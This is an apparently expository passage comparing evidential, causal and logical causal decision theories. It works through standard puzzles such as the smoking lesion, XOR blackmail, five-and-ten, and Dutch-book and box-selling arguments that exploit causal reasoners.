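When common premises determine both facts, the proof has the same graph as the smoking case. Yudkowsky and Soares's version has a lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is conclusive evidence of the lesion, an EDT agent values smoking at

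0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

and abstaining at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. These are also its figures for taking both boxes and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The two problems have the same probabilities under different names, as Allan Gibbard and William Harper observed in 1978, so nothing in the formula lets the EDT agent both smoke and take one box. A logical CDT agent can do both, because the prediction depends on its output and the cancer doesn't.

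Eells's argument that an agent can observe its own inclinations is known as the *tickle defense*, after the tickle of desire the agent feels. Suppose the agent notices that it wants to smoke and concludes that it has the lesion. Its chance of cancer is then 99% whatever it does. Smoking is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000 and abstaining is worth $10,000, so it smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defense and add that the problem is unfair to EDT in another way. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The statistics can be accurate only if the agent lives among people who decide differently, and the agent must also be unaware of this and of its own desires.

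The defense can also change what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can feel, the agent's choice gives no further evidence about the prediction, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor worked through the agent's whole deliberation, the agent can't observe the result before it finishes deliberating, so it takes one box. The defense thus brings EDT close to logical CDT's distinction between things that depend on the output and things that merely share a cause with it. According to Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, some philosophers go further and hold that deliberating agents should treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past.

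The tickle defense fails in XOR blackmail. An updateful EDT agent with perfect knowledge of its desires still pays, even if it already expects to pay, because, given the letter, the termites are correlated with the act itself. It refuses only if it is certain that it will refuse, since it then cannot condition on paying. Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's objection that a theory is not much use if we must first work out the right act and then convince the agent that it will choose that act. The defense also doesn't help in Isaacs and Levinstein's case, because the number of red lights John sees depends on what he actually does.

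The theories disagree in those two cases only because of updating. A case that separates EDT from logical CDT when both are updateless and the agent knows its own inclinations would need a logical fact that influences both the agent's decision and something else it cares about. The agent must also be unable to detect this fact in its own thinking. Such a case is hard to construct. For example, a law of physics might affect both the number of planets and, through evolution, how much people like chewing gum. But an agent that notices it likes gum has already learned whatever chewing would reveal about planets.

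Occasional impulses and accidents look more promising, since an agent can't observe them in advance. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and reverse its choice, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose an EDT agent is almost certain that it will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had struck, leaving the agent with $100 − $1,000 = −$900. So it takes the $1, which confirms its expectation. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

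The EDT agent can avoid this trap by evaluating the conclusion of its reasoning instead of the movement of its hand, because a ray changes only the movement. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, concluding "take the $100" is worth almost exactly $100. An EDT agent that conditions on its procedure's output therefore agrees with logical CDT here.

Logical causal and evidential decision theories still disagree in two cases. In the first, the premises of a proof determine both the choice and the death. In the second, Alice and Bob play a game using different approximations of one ideal procedure. The theories disagree here because Alice can't tell by introspection what that procedure would return.

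### One bet before the choice and one during it

Abram Demski argues that an agent can lose money if the causal expected values it assigns to acts differ from the evidential ones. His argument covers any theory that evaluates acts by intervention, including logical CDT. He published a first version in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and a more careful one in October 2020.

We can build his bets around Alice and Bob, who can each pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice follows logical CDT and cuts the arrows into her output. She has not yet worked out what she will do, and thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse. Conditional on refusing, she expects $1.80 from Bob on average, because her refusal suggests that he refuses too. Under intervention, she expects $5 from him whatever she does. Let U be the amount Bob sends her.

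Before she chooses, a bookmaker sells her a bet for $1. If she refuses to pay Bob, the bet gives her $5 − U (a negative figure means that she owes the bookmaker money). If she pays Bob, it gives her nothing. She is not yet choosing between paying and refusing, so she values the bet by her ordinary beliefs at

0.5 × (5 − 1.80) = $1.60,

and buys it.

While she is choosing, the bookmaker offers a second bet, whether or not she bought the first. It gives her 50 cents, and in return she must hand over $5 − U if she refuses to pay Bob. She now evaluates her options by intervention, under which U averages $5, so she expects to hand over nothing if she refuses. If she pays Bob, she owes nothing anyway. She accepts the second bet in either case:

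| | Alice refuses to pay Bob | Alice pays Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$1.00 + ($5 − U) | −$1.00 |
| Second bet | +$0.50 − ($5 − U) | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

Foreseeing the second bet doesn't help her. By her ordinary beliefs, she would expect to lose $1.10 on it, so the first bet is a sensible precaution.

In general, write edt(a) for the expected utility of act a given that the agent performs it, and cdt(a) for its expected utility under intervention. If cdt(a) is higher, the bookmaker first sells a bet that pays cdt(a) − U when the agent does a. In advance, the agent values this bet at

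P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)),

and while choosing it values the bet at zero. If edt(a) is higher, the bookmaker reverses the payments. He needs to know only these two values and the probability of the act, all of which the agent knows too.

Alice might object that between the bets she learned what she was going to do. Demski answers that she made no new observation, and that she accepts the second bet whichever act she considers. An EDT agent with the same uncertainty would also lose 50 cents if it bought the first bet and then paid Bob. But if it refused to pay him, it would turn down the second bet, so it could gain from the first. Agents unsure of their own choice can therefore lose money under either theory, but only the logical CDT agent loses in every case.

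The source of that uncertainty matters. Suppose an act has a positive probability only because a random device sometimes overrides the agent. The agent's choice then doesn't determine what happens when the device takes over. If a bet pays only in those cases, the agent may sell it because its chosen act makes the bet worthless, and this need not be a mistake.

The argument also weakens as Alice becomes more certain. If the conditional probabilities of Bob's act stay the same, her value for the first bet is

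6.40 × P(refuse) × (1 − P(refuse)) dollars.

This is $1.60 when she is undecided, about 6 cents when she is 99% sure of refusing, and nothing when she is certain. Refusing is then worth $1.80 under both theories, because conditioning on what she already knows changes nothing. Paying has probability zero, so edt(pay) is undefined and a bet on it is worth nothing to her in advance.

An agent that can foresee its own choice therefore avoids exploitation. Demski accepts this, but thinks real agents will rarely be so certain, because working out what their own decision procedures will return takes time. He adds that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents that don't always follow it.

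Alice could also meet Demski's requirement by learning what the ideal procedure returns, because her act would then give her no evidence about Bob's. The tickle defense works the same way. An agent that knows it has the lesion assigns cancer the same probability whether it conditions on its act or intervenes on it, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski treats his argument as a requirement on any theory of logical causation, not as a case for EDT. The requirement applies only to acts with positive probability. EDT has its own trouble with acts of probability zero, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

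An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs about what each act leads to. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of S.

Suppose the agent found a proof of S, even though S sounds false. It would take the $5, so the first half of S would be true. The second half would also be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. The logician Martin Löb proved that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

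The agent's logic is valid, but it treats a true statement about an act it won't take as a description of what that act would bring about. An EDT agent can have a similar problem without searching for proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that is certain it will take $1 instead of $100. It can't condition on taking the $100, so it takes the $1. Soares and Fallenstein think that making the agent slightly unsure of its act only partly solves the problem, because the agent may take the other act only in cases like the cosmic ray.

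One remedy is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent refuses to take any act it can prove it will take. If the agent proved it would take the $5, it would take the $10, which would make the proof wrong. So if its reasoning is sound, it never finds such a proof, and both acts keep a positive probability. But a positive probability doesn't guarantee that the agent has sensible expectations about the act.

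Logical CDT doesn't need the rule if somebody supplies the right graph. The agent sets its output to "take the $10", follows the arrow to the money and finds $10. But if the agent has to construct the graph itself, it might wrongly conclude that taking the $10 leads to nothing. It would then never take the $10 and never discover the error. Once it was certain that it wouldn't take the $10, Demski's bookmaker couldn't exploit it either.

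### Two boxes for a dollar each

Demski's bookmaker offers bets about what the agent will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer exploit physical CDT with a single purchase. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains $3 with a probability of 25%. Buying a box is therefore worth

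0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25.

An EDT agent buys nothing. A physical CDT agent uses the unconditional probability that each box contains money. Let p₀ be the probability that the seller predicted no purchase, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted the first box and the second. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so it buys the box and regrets the purchase as soon as it has paid.

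The buyer loses 25 cents only on average, but the seller can also guarantee a loss. On Monday, after she has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday, so it predicts that it will buy, expects to lose 25 cents, and pays the 20 cents. If it had declined both offers, it would have lost nothing. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it knew that it would follow physical CDT on Tuesday, so the fault lies in Tuesday's choice.

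A logical CDT agent's choice depends on how the seller makes her predictions. If she models the agent's procedure, her prediction depends on the procedure's output. Setting that output to either box leaves that box with a 25% chance of containing money, so the agent buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect the same result from the theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, including Levinstein and Soares's.

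But suppose the seller relies on a hidden trait that influences the agent's choice without depending on it, or watches a different buyer who thinks in a similar way. A logical CDT agent that cuts the arrows into its output then uses the same probabilities as physical CDT. It buys a box that seems worth at least 50 cents and loses 25 cents on average. If it chooses each day separately, it also pays the 20 cents on Monday. An EDT agent loses nothing to either seller. The seller can therefore exploit the remaining disagreement between the two theories without offering any bets on what the agent will do.

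### How causal theorists can reply

Causal theorists can deny that the seller could predict them so well. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that she needs only a small advantage over guessing. If her predictions of which box the buyer takes are right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she didn't predict. The buyer thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, but the one it takes is worth 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. People are often predictable enough for this. After about 2.2 million rounds, one online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had won 61% more rounds than it had lost. A deterministic program whose code the seller has read is completely predictable.

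The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict. Physical CDT allows this when the boxes look equally good, but never strictly prefers it. The seller can also discourage it by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. The toss would then cause her to empty the boxes, so a CDT agent would choose a box directly.

Another reply is that it's acceptable for an agent to evaluate Tuesday's purchase differently on Monday and on Tuesday. EDT has a similar inconsistency when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, since it recommends committing beforehand to take one box but taking both once the agent has seen inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the comparison but argue that the EDT agent's view changes because it sees the money, whereas the only change between Monday and Tuesday is that the buyer's future choice becomes its present one.

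The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes a related argument, described in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He starts with the simplest argument for taking both boxes, which rests on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know of a specific alternative that would leave you better off. He argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Paying on Monday violates the principle for sequences, because declining both offers is certain to leave the buyer 20 cents better off.

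A causal theorist can also revise the theory. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because if the buyer can't randomize, none of its three options is ratifiable. If it expects to buy one box, it would prefer the other, and if it expects to buy neither, it would prefer to buy either one. Choosing a policy for both days prevents the sure loss, since declining both offers is better than paying the 20 cents. But it doesn't prevent the average loss when there is only one day. It can also make the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on whether the agent faced a trivial choice, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor examined it.

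A more promising revision lets the buyer hold several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second box is probably empty. If the buyer judges each option by the set least favorable to it, it buys nothing and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A logical CDT agent could use the same method against the seller who relies on a hidden trait. The drawback is that the agent no longer maximizes expected utility under a single set of probabilities, and all the theories compared here define a good choice as one that does.

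Causal theorists can point out that EDT agents lose money too. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a case with several choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that such a case exists for almost any pair of theories. An updateful EDT agent declines to buy either of the two boxes but sends $1,000 to the predictor who writes about termites, while a physical CDT agent keeps the $1,000 but buys a box. An updateless EDT agent avoids both losses.
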